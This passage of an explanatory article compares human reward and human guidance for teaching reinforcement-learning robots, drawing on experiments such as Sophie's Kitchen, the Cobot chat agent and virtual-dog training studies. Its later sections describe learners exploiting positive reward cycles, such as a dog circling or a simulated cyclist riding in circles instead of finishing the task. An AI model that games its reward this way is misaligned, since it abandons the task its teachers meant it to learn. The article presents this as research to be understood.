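# Human reward or human guidance over actions as ways to teach a reinforcement-learning robot

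## What are the two ways a person can step into a robot's learning?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a machine learns a task through trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earn the highest total score. In the basic version, a programmer writes the rule that produces the scores and then lets the machine learn alone. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person helps while the machine learns, either by judging what it has just done or by indicating what it should do next.

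*Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces the idea of people teaching machines to 1950, when Alan Turing suggested that people might teach a machine much as they teach a child, by pointing things out and naming them. In 1959, John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that could learn from what people told it. The paper divides the help a person gives during a task into feedback, which concerns past actions, and guidance, which concerns future ones. Researchers have built robots around each. Asking which teaches better combines several questions, which an example set in a small kitchen can separate.

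### A robot that learns to bake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) built Sophie's Kitchen, a video game in which a simulated robot learns to bake a cake. The kitchen holds flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The robot can turn left or right, pick an object up, put it down, or use it on another object.

The *state* is everything about the kitchen that affects what happens next: where the robot stands, where each object lies, and whether the bowl is empty or holds flour or a finished mix. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, and the robot can choose from two to seven *actions* in each. The *reward* is the number the robot receives after an action and tries to accumulate over time. Some mistakes in Sophie's Kitchen, such as putting the eggs in the oven, bring a reward of −1 and end the attempt. Suppose a finished cake brings +1 and everything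 else brings 0.

A robot that maximised only its next reward would have no reason to pick up the eggs, because the reward comes only once the cake is made. So the designer sets a *discount factor*, γ (gamma), which determines how much later rewards count. Thomaz and colleagues set it to 0.75, so a reward counts for 0.75 of its full value if it arrives one action later, 0.56 if it arrives two actions later, and about 0.06 if it arrives ten actions later.

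The robot's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*. The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward, with later reward discounted, expected after taking action a in state s. One more quantity will matter later on. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, define the *advantage* of an action as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

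where V(s) is what the robot's current policy would achieve on average from that state. Say the robot is at the shelf, the flour is already in the bowl, picking up the eggs has an action value of 0.20 and turning to the table has 0.10. A robot that does each half the time averages 0.15, so picking up the eggs has an advantage of +0.05. Now let the robot pick up the eggs nine times in ten and hold the two action values fixed. The average rises to 0.19, and the advantage of the very same action falls to 0.01. An action value measures how good an action is. An advantage measures how much better it is than what the robot already does.

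### One step of Q-learning

The robot does not start out with correct action values. It has to estimate them, and the algorithm in Sophie's Kitchen is Q-learning, a standard method that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. After every action the robot revises one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the robot just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest action value in that state. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α (alpha) sets what fraction of that difference the robot adds to the old estimate. Thomaz and colleagues set α to 0.3.

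The robot picks up the eggs, an action with an old estimated value of 0.20. It receives no reward because there is no cake yet. In the new state, the best action is to use the eggs on the bowl, which has an action value of 0.40. The fresh estimate for picking up the eggs is 0 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30, which is 0.10 higher than the old one. The new action value is therefore 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.23.

Learning this way is slow, which is why letting a person help is appealing. Every estimate starts at zero and stays there until the robot bakes a cake by chance. That first success raises only the value of the last action, from 0 to 0.3. If the robot bakes a second cake by the same steps, the value of the action before that rises to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07. A recipe of ten actions needs ten successes before the first action's estimate changes, and until then the robot chooses that action at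 random.

### Four messages

A person watching a robot learn might send "+1" just after it picks up the eggs, "that was right", "pick up the eggs next", or, after watching two whole attempts, "this run was better than that one".

According to Najar and Chetouani, a designer can put such messages into the reward, the action values, the policy, or a single decision, as when the robot carries out an instruction once without changing its stored policy. The policy and the single decision both concern the choice of action, so they can share a heading here. Designers usually use comparisons between runs to fit a model of what the person wants. This model is a function that gives higher totals to the runs the person preferred, and the robot then learns from it as if it were an ordinary reward.

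| Message | What it concerns | Where a designer can put it |
|---|---|---|
| "+1" | an action just taken | the reward, the action value, or the choice of action |
| "That was right" | an action just taken | the choice of action, or, once converted to a number, the reward or the action value |
| "Pick up the eggs next" | an action not yet taken | the choice of action, or the reward, as a bonus for obeying |
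| "This run was better than that one" | two whole attempts | a learned model of what the person wants |

Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. Najar and Chetouani found "advice" applied to instructions, feedback, demonstrations and constraints on action values. In one method, a person labels an action "bad" and the algorithm removes it from the options in that state. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, classify this as exploration, but note that some researchers call it policy shaping.

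### What the person sends and what the algorithm does with it

Most rows of the table have more than one entry in the last column, which causes a good deal of confusion. The *channel* is what the person sends, and the *interpretation* is what the algorithm takes it to mean, which in practice a designer decides. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this distinction. An interface records a raw measurement, such as a button press, a slider position or a sentence. A translation step then turns the measurement into a target (the piece of behaviour the message is about) and a value for that target. According to the paper, most machine learning work assumes that the translation does nothing for buttons and sliders, so the algorithm uses the raw number.

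That assumption is a choice. In this example, a person presses "+1" after the robot has picked up the eggs, and the starting numbers are the same as before.

A designer who treats the press as reward adds it to r. The fresh estimate becomes 1 + 0.30 = 1.30, and the action value rises from 0.20 to 0.53. The press can also raise the value of the earlier action, turning towards the shelf, even though the person praised only picking up the eggs. If picking up the eggs is now the best action in that state, the next update for turning will include 0.75 × 0.53, about 0.40, instead of the 0.17 it would have included without the press.

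A designer can also treat the press as a direct rating of the action. Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti did this in 1994, as Najar and Chetouani recount, by setting the discount factor to zero. The update then moves the action's value towards 1, from 0.20 to 0.20 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.44. It doesn't include the value of whatever follows, so turning to the shelf gains nothing.

The designer can instead leave the action values alone and count the press as evidence that picking up the eggs is the right action here. This is the idea behind policy shaping. Suppose the robot keeps a preference score for each action and chooses each one with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If there are two actions with equal scores, each has a probability of 50%. Adding 0.3 to the score for picking up the eggs raises its probability to 57%.

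A robot can simply carry out an instruction such as "Pick up the eggs next", but an instruction can also be turned into a reward. In a 1992 system by Jeffery Clouse and Paul Utgoff, described by Najar and Chetouani, the algorithm reinforced whichever action the person proposed. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) lists three uses for an instruction: the robot can execute it, incorporate it into what it is learning about the task, or build a separate model of the instructions and choose between that model and its own policy according to how confident each is. The robot in that paper detects that a person has made a gesture, but has to learn from the results which action the gesture refers to.

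The robot has to interpret what a reward refers to as well as its value. In Sophie's Kitchen, the robot keeps moving while the person adjusts the reward with the mouse, so it may be doing something else by the time "+1" arrives. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that there is always some delay, and that the person may have meant one moment or a whole sequence. Deciding which recent actions a reward refers to is the problem of *credit assignment*. Thomaz and colleagues found that people also send rewards to encourage actions the robot has not yet taken, so a reward may not refer to a past action at all.

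Choosing between reward and guidance means deciding both what the person should send and what the algorithm should do with it. An experiment that compares button presses used as reward with spoken instructions used to guide the choice of action changes both at once. If the robot learns better from the instructions, we can't tell whether they were the better signal or whether button presses would have worked as well if the algorithm had used them differently.

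Some differences between reward and guidance remain, though, however the robot interprets them. *The Actor-Advisor* (2019), a paper on mixing outside advice into a robot's policy, points out that feedback arrives after the act, while an instruction can stop the robot first. A person who gives only feedback can't keep the robot from putting the eggs in the oven, and even a well-interpreted complaint helps only with the next batch. But instructions require more of the teacher. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that guiding a robot's exploration assumes a person who knows the task well enough to identify at least one nearly optimal way of doing it. Many people can tell a bad cake from a good one without being able to say what the robot should have done at a particular step.

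### Defining a task or speeding it up

A person's help can also serve two purposes, either speeding up learning of a task that is already defined or defining the task itself. In the kitchen example, a programmer has already defined the task by making a cake worth +1, and the person only helps the robot get there sooner. Metz and colleagues imagine a household robot that must learn where its new owners like things stowed and which of its habits they cannot stand. Nobody has written a reward for that, so the signals the owners send are the only definition of the task the robot will get.

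Poole and Lee draw a similar line between "aptitude", which covers whether and how fast a machine can learn, and "alignment", which is whether it learns what the person intended. Methods do not always carry over from one job to the other. Najar and Chetouani describe a form of reward shaping, due to Brad Knox and Peter Stone, in which the robot maximises

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a).

R is the programmer's reward, Ĥ is a learned prediction of the reward the person would give, and β is a weight that shrinks over time. Shrinking β makes sense when R defines the task, because the person's influence is strong early on, when the robot most needs it, and fades before the person's mistakes can do lasting harm. Without R, the robot would be left with no task as β shrinks.

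The standard of success also depends on whether the task has a programmed reward. If it does, researchers can count how many attempts the robot needs before it reliably bakes a cake, regardless of the teacher's opinion of the training. If the person defines the task instead, nothing corrects the robot when it misreads a signal, and it may learn to do the wrong task very well.

The four messages are not equally suited to the two jobs. "+1" can do either. Comparisons between runs suit tasks where no reward exists, because they supply one. "Pick up the eggs next" mostly speeds up learning, because it gives the robot a step without the reason for it. An instruction for each of the 10,000 states would amount to a complete policy, but it would leave the robot with almost nothing to learn.

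### Why robots raise the stakes

A program learning a video game can make up for a bad teacher by playing millions of games, but a robot usually can't practice that much. Najar and colleagues say leading learning algorithms need millions of iterations to solve a real-world problem. If each action in a real kitchen took ten seconds, a million actions would take 116 days nonstop. The researchers add that a robot exploring on its own can damage itself or other objects, or hurt people nearby. In the simulated Sophie's Kitchen, putting eggs in the oven only results in the loss of one point and a restart.

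Thomaz and colleagues start from the observation that nobody can program in advance everything a robot will need over years in a home or a hospital, so the people who live and work there will have to teach it. Those people won't know how the algorithm works, and they will use a button in whatever way seems natural.

Even with better algorithms, costly data collection and safety risks still hold back reinforcement learning on real robots, according to *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026). Its method builds on *intervention*, in which a person takes control of the robot or corrects its action while it is learning. Interventions, too, can be interpreted in different ways. This method treats a takeover as a preference and uses it to reassign credit over the stretches of behaviour that went badly. HIL-SERL, an established system, adds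 the person's corrections to the stored experience from which the robot learns. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses the intervention to shape the policy update directly. *ROVE* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots, assumes that people often steer such complicated bodies badly, and treats their corrections as a mixture of good and poor ones.

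## How do people actually use a reward button?

An algorithm that adds a person's button presses to the robot's reward depends on the assumption that the person uses each press to judge what the robot has just done. Several groups had already built robots and game characters that learned this way when Thomaz and colleagues designed Sophie's Kitchen to test whether the assumption holds.

### Eighteen people and a mouse

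The game starts with the robot and all five objects at the shelf. The robot can carry only one object at a time, so baking a cake takes a lot of fetching. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006), the doctoral thesis that contains the experiment, lists a successful sequence of 28 actions.

Eighteen people from the MIT campus took part. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, though the ratings varied widely, so they were probably more technical than the people who will teach robots in homes and hospitals. Each person trained the robot for as long as they thought necessary, and the experimenter then tested whether it could bake a cake alone. Everyone received $5, plus a bonus that depended on how quickly and how well the robot learned. Only one person failed to teach it the task.

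The teacher could help the robot only by using the mouse. Clicking on the kitchen opened a small box. Dragging up made the box greener, dragging down made it redder, and releasing the button sent the robot a number between −1 and 1. If two messages arrived during one action, the robot received only the later one. The game also gave its own rewards, including a penalty of 0.04 for each step that did not reach the goal. A fully green box, worth 1, therefore offset the penalties for 25 steps, which gave the teacher a great deal of influence.

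People could also start the click on an object, which then lit up. According to the instructions, this told Sophie "this is what I'm talking about". The game recorded the object, but the learning algorithm ignored it and treated the reward like any other. Thomaz added these object rewards to see whether people would rather comment on one part of a scene than on all of it, but they turned out to be useful because they showed what people were pointing at.

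### Praise for an empty bowl

Of the 18 people, 8 gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object the robot had last used. If people used these rewards to judge what the robot had already done, most of the rewards should have gone to that object.

That mismatch is suggestive, but it could have other causes. Praise for the flour may arrive late, after the robot has moved on to the eggs. Some actions also involve two objects. If the robot pours flour into a bowl and the person then clicks on the bowl, the person is plainly giving feedback on the pouring, even if the software counts the flour as the last object used.

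Thomaz and colleagues therefore looked for a case in which a message about a past action would make no sense. They chose moments when the robot was facing the shelf and the bowl or tray sat empty on it. Nothing had yet been done with the empty object that deserved praise, so they reasoned that a green message on it could only mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 people gave rewards of this kind.

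A reward meant for an action the robot has not yet taken is a *future-directed reward*, also called an anticipatory reward. Q-learning cannot represent one. Suppose the robot has just put the flour back on the shelf without using it, and the person gives a positive reward on the bowl to encourage the robot to pick it up. The algorithm credits the reward to the last action, so it raises the value of putting the flour back and leaves the value of picking up the bowl unchanged.

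In interviews after the game, many people said they had used object rewards to show the robot which object to use next or which one to leave alone. Some added that this "didn't seem to work".

### How far the evidence goes

Other people said in the same interviews that they had not understood what the object rewards meant to the robot. The figure of 15 out of 18 may include people like this, because one such reward was enough for a person to count. Suppose someone tried out the feature at the start of the game by sending five green messages to objects picked at random. All five objects, including the bowl and the tray, are on the shelf at that point, so the chance of rewarding the bowl or the tray at least once is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. We can't tell from the interviews how many of the 15 were experimenting in this way, because the interviews were informal chats without set questions, and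 neither the paper nor the thesis reports how many people gave each answer.

Thomaz and colleagues also slightly overstate their case when they say that an empty bowl or tray on the shelf would not be part of any desired sequence. In the 28-action sequence from the thesis, the tray stays empty on the shelf for the first 19 actions while the robot keeps coming back for ingredients, so a person could be praising the robot for turning back to the shelf. But that doesn't explain why the person clicked on the tray in particular, so "use this next" is still the better guess.

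The paper stresses that people used the button for guidance even though they had been told that their messages were feedback. The written instructions do say that players can't tell Sophie what to do and are "only allowed to give Sophie feedback", but they never say that feedback has to concern the past. "This is what I'm talking about" is also a natural thing to say while pointing at the object you want someone to pick up. Thomaz's instructions for a later online version specified that players could give feedback "after Sophie does an action". It is fairer to say that the people in the first experiment had an ambiguous button, a bonus for fast learning and no other way to steer, and that many of them tried to steer with the button.

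The experiment is good evidence that a substantial number of people send future-directed rewards. Well over half the participants gave a sizeable share of their bowl and tray rewards while those objects were empty on the shelf. That is harder to explain as a stray click or two, and the interviews support the same conclusion. The experiment gives no estimate of how much of the total reward was about the future, because only object rewards show what the person was pointing at. A green box in the middle of the kitchen might mean "well done" or "yes, keep going that way", and the logs don't show which. Thomaz later gave people a separate button for guidance, which tests more directly whether they wanted one.

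In *How people talk when teaching a robot* (Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues, 2008), people had no button and instead spoke freely to a robotic dinosaur as it chose which toy buildings to knock down. They didn't wait for the robot to finish before they spoke. The researchers sorted the speech by timing. "Direction" came before an action, "guidance" came while the robot was showing what it intended to do, and "feedback" came after it had finished. Direction and guidance are both attempts to influence an action that hasn't happened yet. Speech makes such attempts easy, so the study can't establish what a mouse click on a bowl meant, but it does make it less likely that people wanted to steer Sophie only because of its interface.

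If a robot reaches towards the eggs and the person presses "+1" before it touches them, the press falls into the middle category, because the person is approving an action the robot is visibly about to take. An algorithm that assigns the press to the last completed action will credit the wrong one, even though the person judged the robot's behaviour correctly and reacted promptly.

### Why most rewards were positive

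On average, 69.8% of the rewards people gave Sophie were positive. Most participants gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against the researchers' first explanation, that Sophie was earning more praise as she improved.

Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have treated the robot as a social being that needed encouragement, and felt bad about punishing it. Several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or people may have stopped punishing the robot because punishment seemed to have no effect. After a negative reward, Q-learning lowers one number and the robot carries on, so it can look as if the robot ignored the punishment.

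Thomaz followed up the second idea with a robot that responded visibly to negative reward. If it received a reward below −0.25 and its last action was reversible, it undid the action, for example by putting down whatever it had just picked up. Thomaz reasoned that people who give negative feedback mean both that the last action was bad and that the robot should now do something about it. Ninety-seven people trained either the ordinary robot or the new one in a shortened online version of the game. Average failures fell from 6.94 with the ordinary robot to 4.37 with the new one, and the number of actions before the first successful cake fell from about 209 to 165.

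Undoing mistakes clearly helped the robot. But the thesis compares how well the two robots learned and doesn't report whether people punished the responsive one more often, so its experiment doesn't show whether people hold back negative rewards because nothing seems to happen when they give them.

Two features of the original game may also have contributed to this bias. When people used a green box to point to the next object, the game logged a positive reward even if the robot had done nothing right, so some of the apparent generosity may have been guidance. This would also explain why the bias appeared so early, when the robot needed the most direction. The game also already punished disasters. An untrained robot presumably causes many of them before it bakes anything, so people may have seen little need to punish them again.

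The choice of algorithm depends on which explanation is right. If people give extra reward out of kindness, the robot could subtract a typical level of praise and treat the rest as their judgement. If they are using reward to encourage a future action, subtracting a constant won't help, because the reward is attached to the wrong action.

### Teachers change as they teach

People gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action over a whole session, and the rate rose through the first three quarters of training. By the third quarter, many people gave about one reward per action, and some gave more.

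Thomaz and colleagues attribute the rise to people working out how the robot learns. Participants described it as a "stage" learner, one that blundered about and then improved all at once. Q-learning does look like this from outside, because the benefit of feedback appears only when the robot starts again after a failure. Several people said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though the robot hadn't reacted to it at the time. This timing is a drawback, because early rewards help the algorithm more than late ones.

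A simpler explanation is that the rate may have risen because the robot improved. People mostly sent praise, and a robot that is getting better gives them more to praise. The early data rule out improvement as the cause of the positive bias, but not of the rising rate. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how often people rewarded equally good actions early and late in training, and the paper reports only the overall ratio.

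By contrast, many people tried object rewards at first and then gave them up, reporting that they "did not seem to be working". They were right, since the algorithm did not use the information about which object was rewarded. They had worked this out by watching the robot, without any explanation of the software. The number of future-directed rewards late in a session is therefore a poor guide to how much people want to steer the robot, because someone who has learned that pointing to an object is useless will stop doing it.

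A software fault on the first day interrupted four people's sessions, so some analyses cover only the 13 people who completed the whole task. The interrupted sessions still count towards the overall figures on how people used rewards. Comparing early with late training requires a complete session, so the findings about the rising rate and the abandoned object rewards probably come from those 13 people.

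People's adaptation is also a mathematical problem, because Q-learning assumes that an action taken in a given state earns reward according to a fixed rule. Kim and colleagues found that people varied what they said to the dinosaur according to how well it had been doing, so the same choice could earn different responses. A later experiment with a virtual dog directly examined this dependence on past performance.

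### When the feedback dries up

Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to give less feedback as the session went on, because people had done so with an earlier learning agent. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes that agent, a program that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community whose members chat in virtual rooms. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two members to each other or keeping quiet. Any member could reward or punish it with a command. It also counted a typed hug as mild praise and a typed spank as mild punishment.

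Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received feedback on 3,171 of them, or about one in twenty. Of the 254 people who gave any feedback, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer. One member, whom the paper calls User M, accounted for 594 of the 3,171 events.

The average reward fell over the five months, even though Cobot had learned at least one user's preferences. In most reinforcement learning experiments, a falling reward would mean that the program was getting worse. User M liked "roll calls", a game in which someone announces a complaint and everyone who shares it joins in. The policy Cobot learned for User M chose roll calls with a probability of 0.99, and Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards them whenever User M was in the room. Even so, User M gave feedback less and less often. Isbell and colleagues conclude that satisfied people see no need to keep rewarding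 behaviour they already like. They add that tastes drift, and that a joke people enjoyed in May may irritate them by October.

Differences between the teachers' situations could explain why feedback rose with Sophie and fell with Cobot. Sophie's teachers had nothing else to do, typically trained for about half an hour, and could earn a bonus based on the result. Cobot's were volunteers in the middle of a conversation, and their training had no set end. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. But the owner of a household robot, who has other things to do and will live with it for years, is in a situation much closer to User M's. The rewards people give in a laboratory session may therefore be a poor guide to what happens in the second month, when the robot has to interpret its owner's silence.

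With Cobot, confusion also led people to give misleading rewards without intending to steer it. Besides the actions it was learning to choose, Cobot had an older set of fixed responses to what people said to it. Some members couldn't tell the two apart and occasionally rewarded a fixed response. Cobot's algorithm then credited the reward to whichever learned action had come last.

### Volunteered and requested feedback

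If people stop giving feedback, a robot could ask for it. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how asking changes the feedback. In a virtual-reality workshop, people sorted crates by the colour of the objects inside while a humanoid robot brought and removed the crates, crossing paths with two other robots. Participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to rate whether the humanoid kept enough distance from everyone else. One group could open the feedback panel whenever they wanted. For the other group, it popped up after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt.

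Forty-eight people completed the experiment. The researchers excluded four who gave no feedback, which left 23 in the group that volunteered feedback and 21 in the group that answered requests. People who received requests gave more feedback, averaging 9.2 responses each against 5.2 for the volunteers, and did not report a noticeably higher mental load. The real gap may be wider. If the four excluded people were all in the volunteer group, which seems likely, including them would lower that group's average to about 4.5.

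The requested answers were also more positive, at 93% thumbs-up compared with 78% for the volunteered ones. On those averages, a person who volunteered feedback gave about 1.2 thumbs-down during the session, and a person answering requests gave about 0.6, despite responding almost twice as often.

Among people who volunteered their answers, those who reported feeling safer in a questionnaire afterwards had given a larger share of thumbs-up. In the other group there was almost no such relationship. The estimated difference between the two relationships was 1.0 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.9. The interval excludes zero, but the difference could be anything from slight to large.

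Coroiu and colleagues also suggest that volunteered feedback responds better to physical danger than requested feedback does, but their results don't support this. They calculated how close the robot had come to colliding with the person in the five seconds before each response. The estimated difference between the groups was 0.16, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.35, which includes zero. If anything, requested feedback followed physical danger slightly better. Among people answering requests, greater danger went with slightly fewer thumbs-up, with an estimate of −0.114. Adding 0.16 gives about +0.05 for people who volunteered feedback, so their thumbs-up became no rarer as the danger increased.

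The researchers acknowledge two weaknesses in the requests. They appeared just after the robot had completed a delivery, when people are likely to approve. The robots also stopped automatically when they came within a metre of anyone, so the distance was always literally "sufficient", even if it felt uncomfortable. People might have answered quite differently if asked just after a near miss.

The robot in this experiment didn't learn from the feedback. A standard navigation program controlled it throughout, so the experiment measured what people communicate but didn't test which kind of feedback would train a better robot. What people communicate is still worth measuring, because the field has paid more attention to how much feedback they give. In the same paper, Coroiu and colleagues review 20 studies of robots learning from human feedback published between 2020 and 2025. They cite eight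 that counted people's responses, two that looked at whether the responses were correct, and one that looked at their timing.

### Children as teachers

Correctness is easy to check when the task has right answers, as a school quiz does. Tarakli (2025), in *Teachable Robots for Education*, had children aged 8 and 9 teach a small humanoid robot French in their classrooms. For each question, the robot chose one of three answers, the child pressed "correct" or "incorrect", and the algorithm treated the press as a direct rating of that answer. Fifty-eight children took part, and the analysis covers 53.

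The children judged the robot's answers correctly 89% of the time for words for parts of the body, and 74% of the time for a grammar game in which the robot sorted words into masculine, feminine and plural. They also differed much more from one another in the grammar game. The 74% is less impressive than it looks, because a child who pressed "incorrect" every time would have been right about 67% of the time at first, when the robot was guessing among three answers. Teachers can't use a reward button to pass on knowledge they don't have, and these children were still learning the grammar themselves.

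Like Sophie's teachers, the children changed with practice. In the vocabulary game, they typically took 12.6 seconds to respond to the robot's answer in the first five rounds and 9.3 seconds in the last five. They also consulted the help panel less. Neither change appeared in the grammar game.

There is no sign of future-directed reward in this study, but the design left little opportunity for it. The buttons appeared only after the robot had answered, their labels referred to that answer, and the robot waited for a response. If none came within ten seconds, it prompted the child. When the child responded, the robot acknowledged the response aloud and turned its eyes green or red. This design makes clear which action a press refers to, but it suits a quiz much better than a kitchen task. A robot that kept working, as Sophie did, could have taken several more actions in the nine or more seconds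 these children needed to decide, and Q-learning would have credited their feedback to the last of those actions.

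## What goes wrong when human reward is treated as the robot's own reward?

Adding a person's button presses to the reward in Q-learning can cause two problems. A press meant to encourage the robot's next action raises the value of its last one instead. Even when every press is credited to the action the person meant, the combined reward can make the robot avoid the goal.

### Praise for the wrong action

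In the earlier example from Sophie's Kitchen, the person praised the empty bowl to mean "pick it up" just after the robot had put the flour down. Suppose the person sends +1 while every action value is still zero. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75, and leaving out the game's small penalty for each step, the update is

Q(put down the flour) = 0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.3.

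The value of picking up the bowl stays at 0. If the robot happens to pick up the flour again, it receives no reward, but it can again take an action worth 0.3, so the value of picking up the flour rises to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07. From then on, a robot that chooses the highest-valued action will pick up the flour instead of the bowl whenever its hands are empty. If the person clicks on the bowl again when the robot next puts the flour down, the value of putting it down rises to about 0.53.

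The effect of a single stray press fades, because each time the robot repeats the action without reward, its estimate of the action's value drops. But if someone presses to mean "pick it up" and the robot ignores them, they have good reason to press again.

Designers can correct for slow reactions. In Knox and Stone (2014), *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, the program controlling a simulated robot in a maze credited each press to what the robot had been doing 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier. This works for late praise, but it can't help with praise for the bowl, because the action the person has in mind hasn't happened yet.

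### A loop that pays better than the goal

Now assume that the robot credits every press to the right action. It has to walk along a corridor of three cells, from the start to the middle to the goal, where the attempt ends. The person gives +1 for each step toward the goal and nothing for a step back. These rewards are sensible as judgements of single steps.

At a discount factor of 0.75, a robot that walks straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. A robot that shuttles between the start and the middle forever earns +1 on every second step, which adds up to

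1 + 0.75² + 0.75⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5625) ≈ 2.29.

A robot that maximises human reward will never finish its task if it can collect more reward by repeating a loop of actions. Such a loop is called a *positive reward cycle*. In the kitchen, if a person praised the robot for picking up the eggs and kept quiet when it put them down, the robot could keep repeating those two actions.

In the middle cell, looping is worth more than finishing if the discount factor, γ, is above about 0.618. Sophie's was 0.75. Finishing earns 1. Stepping back earns nothing at first and then the value of the loop one step later, for a discounted total of γ / (1 − γ²). This total is greater than 1 when γ² + γ > 1, which gives the threshold of about 0.618.

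| Discount factor | Walk to the goal | Loop, with nothing for a step back | Loop, with −1 for a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 50.25 | 0.50 |

A punishment of −1 for each step back removes the incentive at any discount factor below 1. A smaller punishment can be enough. At a discount factor of 0.75, the person has to take away a little over 0.31, but at 0.99 they have to take away 0.97, which cancels nearly all of the praise. The person could instead raise the reward for reaching the goal, but at 0.99 it would have to be about 50.

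The positive bias matters because people who praise right steps and let wrong ones pass will reward loops without knowing it. Sophie's teachers, whose rewards were 69.8% positive, were not unusual. Knox and Stone reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward in total, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs couldn't clear even ten lines a game, yet their teachers still praised them more than they punished them.

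### Dogs that will not go into the house

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether people do this when they train a virtual dog. The map is a three-by-three grid. The dog starts at the bottom left, the house is at the top right, and a garden covers the four tiles at the bottom right. The dog should walk around the garden to the house, going up twice and then right twice.

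Thirty-nine people each watched 24 different dogs take one step each, covering every possible move on the map. After each step, they set a slider between a mild electric shock (−1) and a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The researchers then added up the rewards each person would have given a dog for going round in a circle: up, up, right, down into the garden, down again, and left to the start. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

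The bias towards praise can't explain this result. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports the same experiment in more detail, and the average response over all the steps was −0.03, almost exactly balanced. Circling earns a positive total because three of the six steps follow the correct route and a fourth takes the dog out of the garden, so only two are plainly wrong. A strict teacher who gave +1 for each of the four and −1 for each of the two would still give +2 per lap. At a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever would be worth about 34 and going into the house about 3.9. At 0.75, going into the house would be worth more, 2.7 against 2.2. The −1 that solves the problem in the corridor therefore doesn't solve it in general.

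When the researchers asked, 35 of the 39 people said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so few seem to have assumed that no dog would put up with scolding for the sake of praise. The wording of the scale made little difference. In a repeat with 80 people, half used a scale of purely physical responses, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used a scale of purely verbal ones. Thirty-six of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal scale produced at least one loop with a positive total.

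People also used the slider in different ways. One large group rewarded right steps and punished wrong ones. Another group of about the same size rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. A dog could maximise its reward from the second group by pacing up and down the path.

Judging isolated steps by 24 different dogs is an unusual way to teach, and a real teacher might stop rewarding the early steps once the dog had learned them. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight "days". The dog followed a script, so it improved whatever they did, performed perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the circle on day eight. The circle still received an average reward of +0.67, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total. When 41 new people trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before walking the circle, the average fell to +0.19,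 with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.55. People do reduce their rewards, and the average reward for this circle may disappear given enough time, but a dog that maximised reward would probably never have reached seven perfect days in a row.

The 2019 paper therefore also tested learners that responded to feedback. In each of three versions, 180 people trained a learner for ten days of at most ten steps each, using five buttons. Four of the six learning algorithms treated the button presses as reward, and the other two treated them as evidence about which action the teacher considered right. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the two that used the presses as evidence consistently learned to finish. Because the signal was the same in every group, the difference came from how the algorithm interpreted it.

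Two findings make the reward cycle the likely cause. First, some of the reward-maximising learners could plan ahead using a map of the task, which makes it easier to find a loop that yields a net reward, and people had less success teaching these than teaching the ones that learned by trial and error. Second, when Ho and colleagues replaced the people with a simulated teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished detours, all six algorithms learned the task in the time allowed. The human teachers didn't teach that way, and there was no sign that they reduced their rewards for the early steps when the learner exploited them.

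These people had at most 100 steps to work out what was wrong, and nobody had told them how their learner used the buttons. The experiments show what untrained people do by default. A short warning about loops might help, though the researchers point out that people who understand reinforcement learning make the same mistake. In 1998, for example, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles.

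### Looking less far ahead

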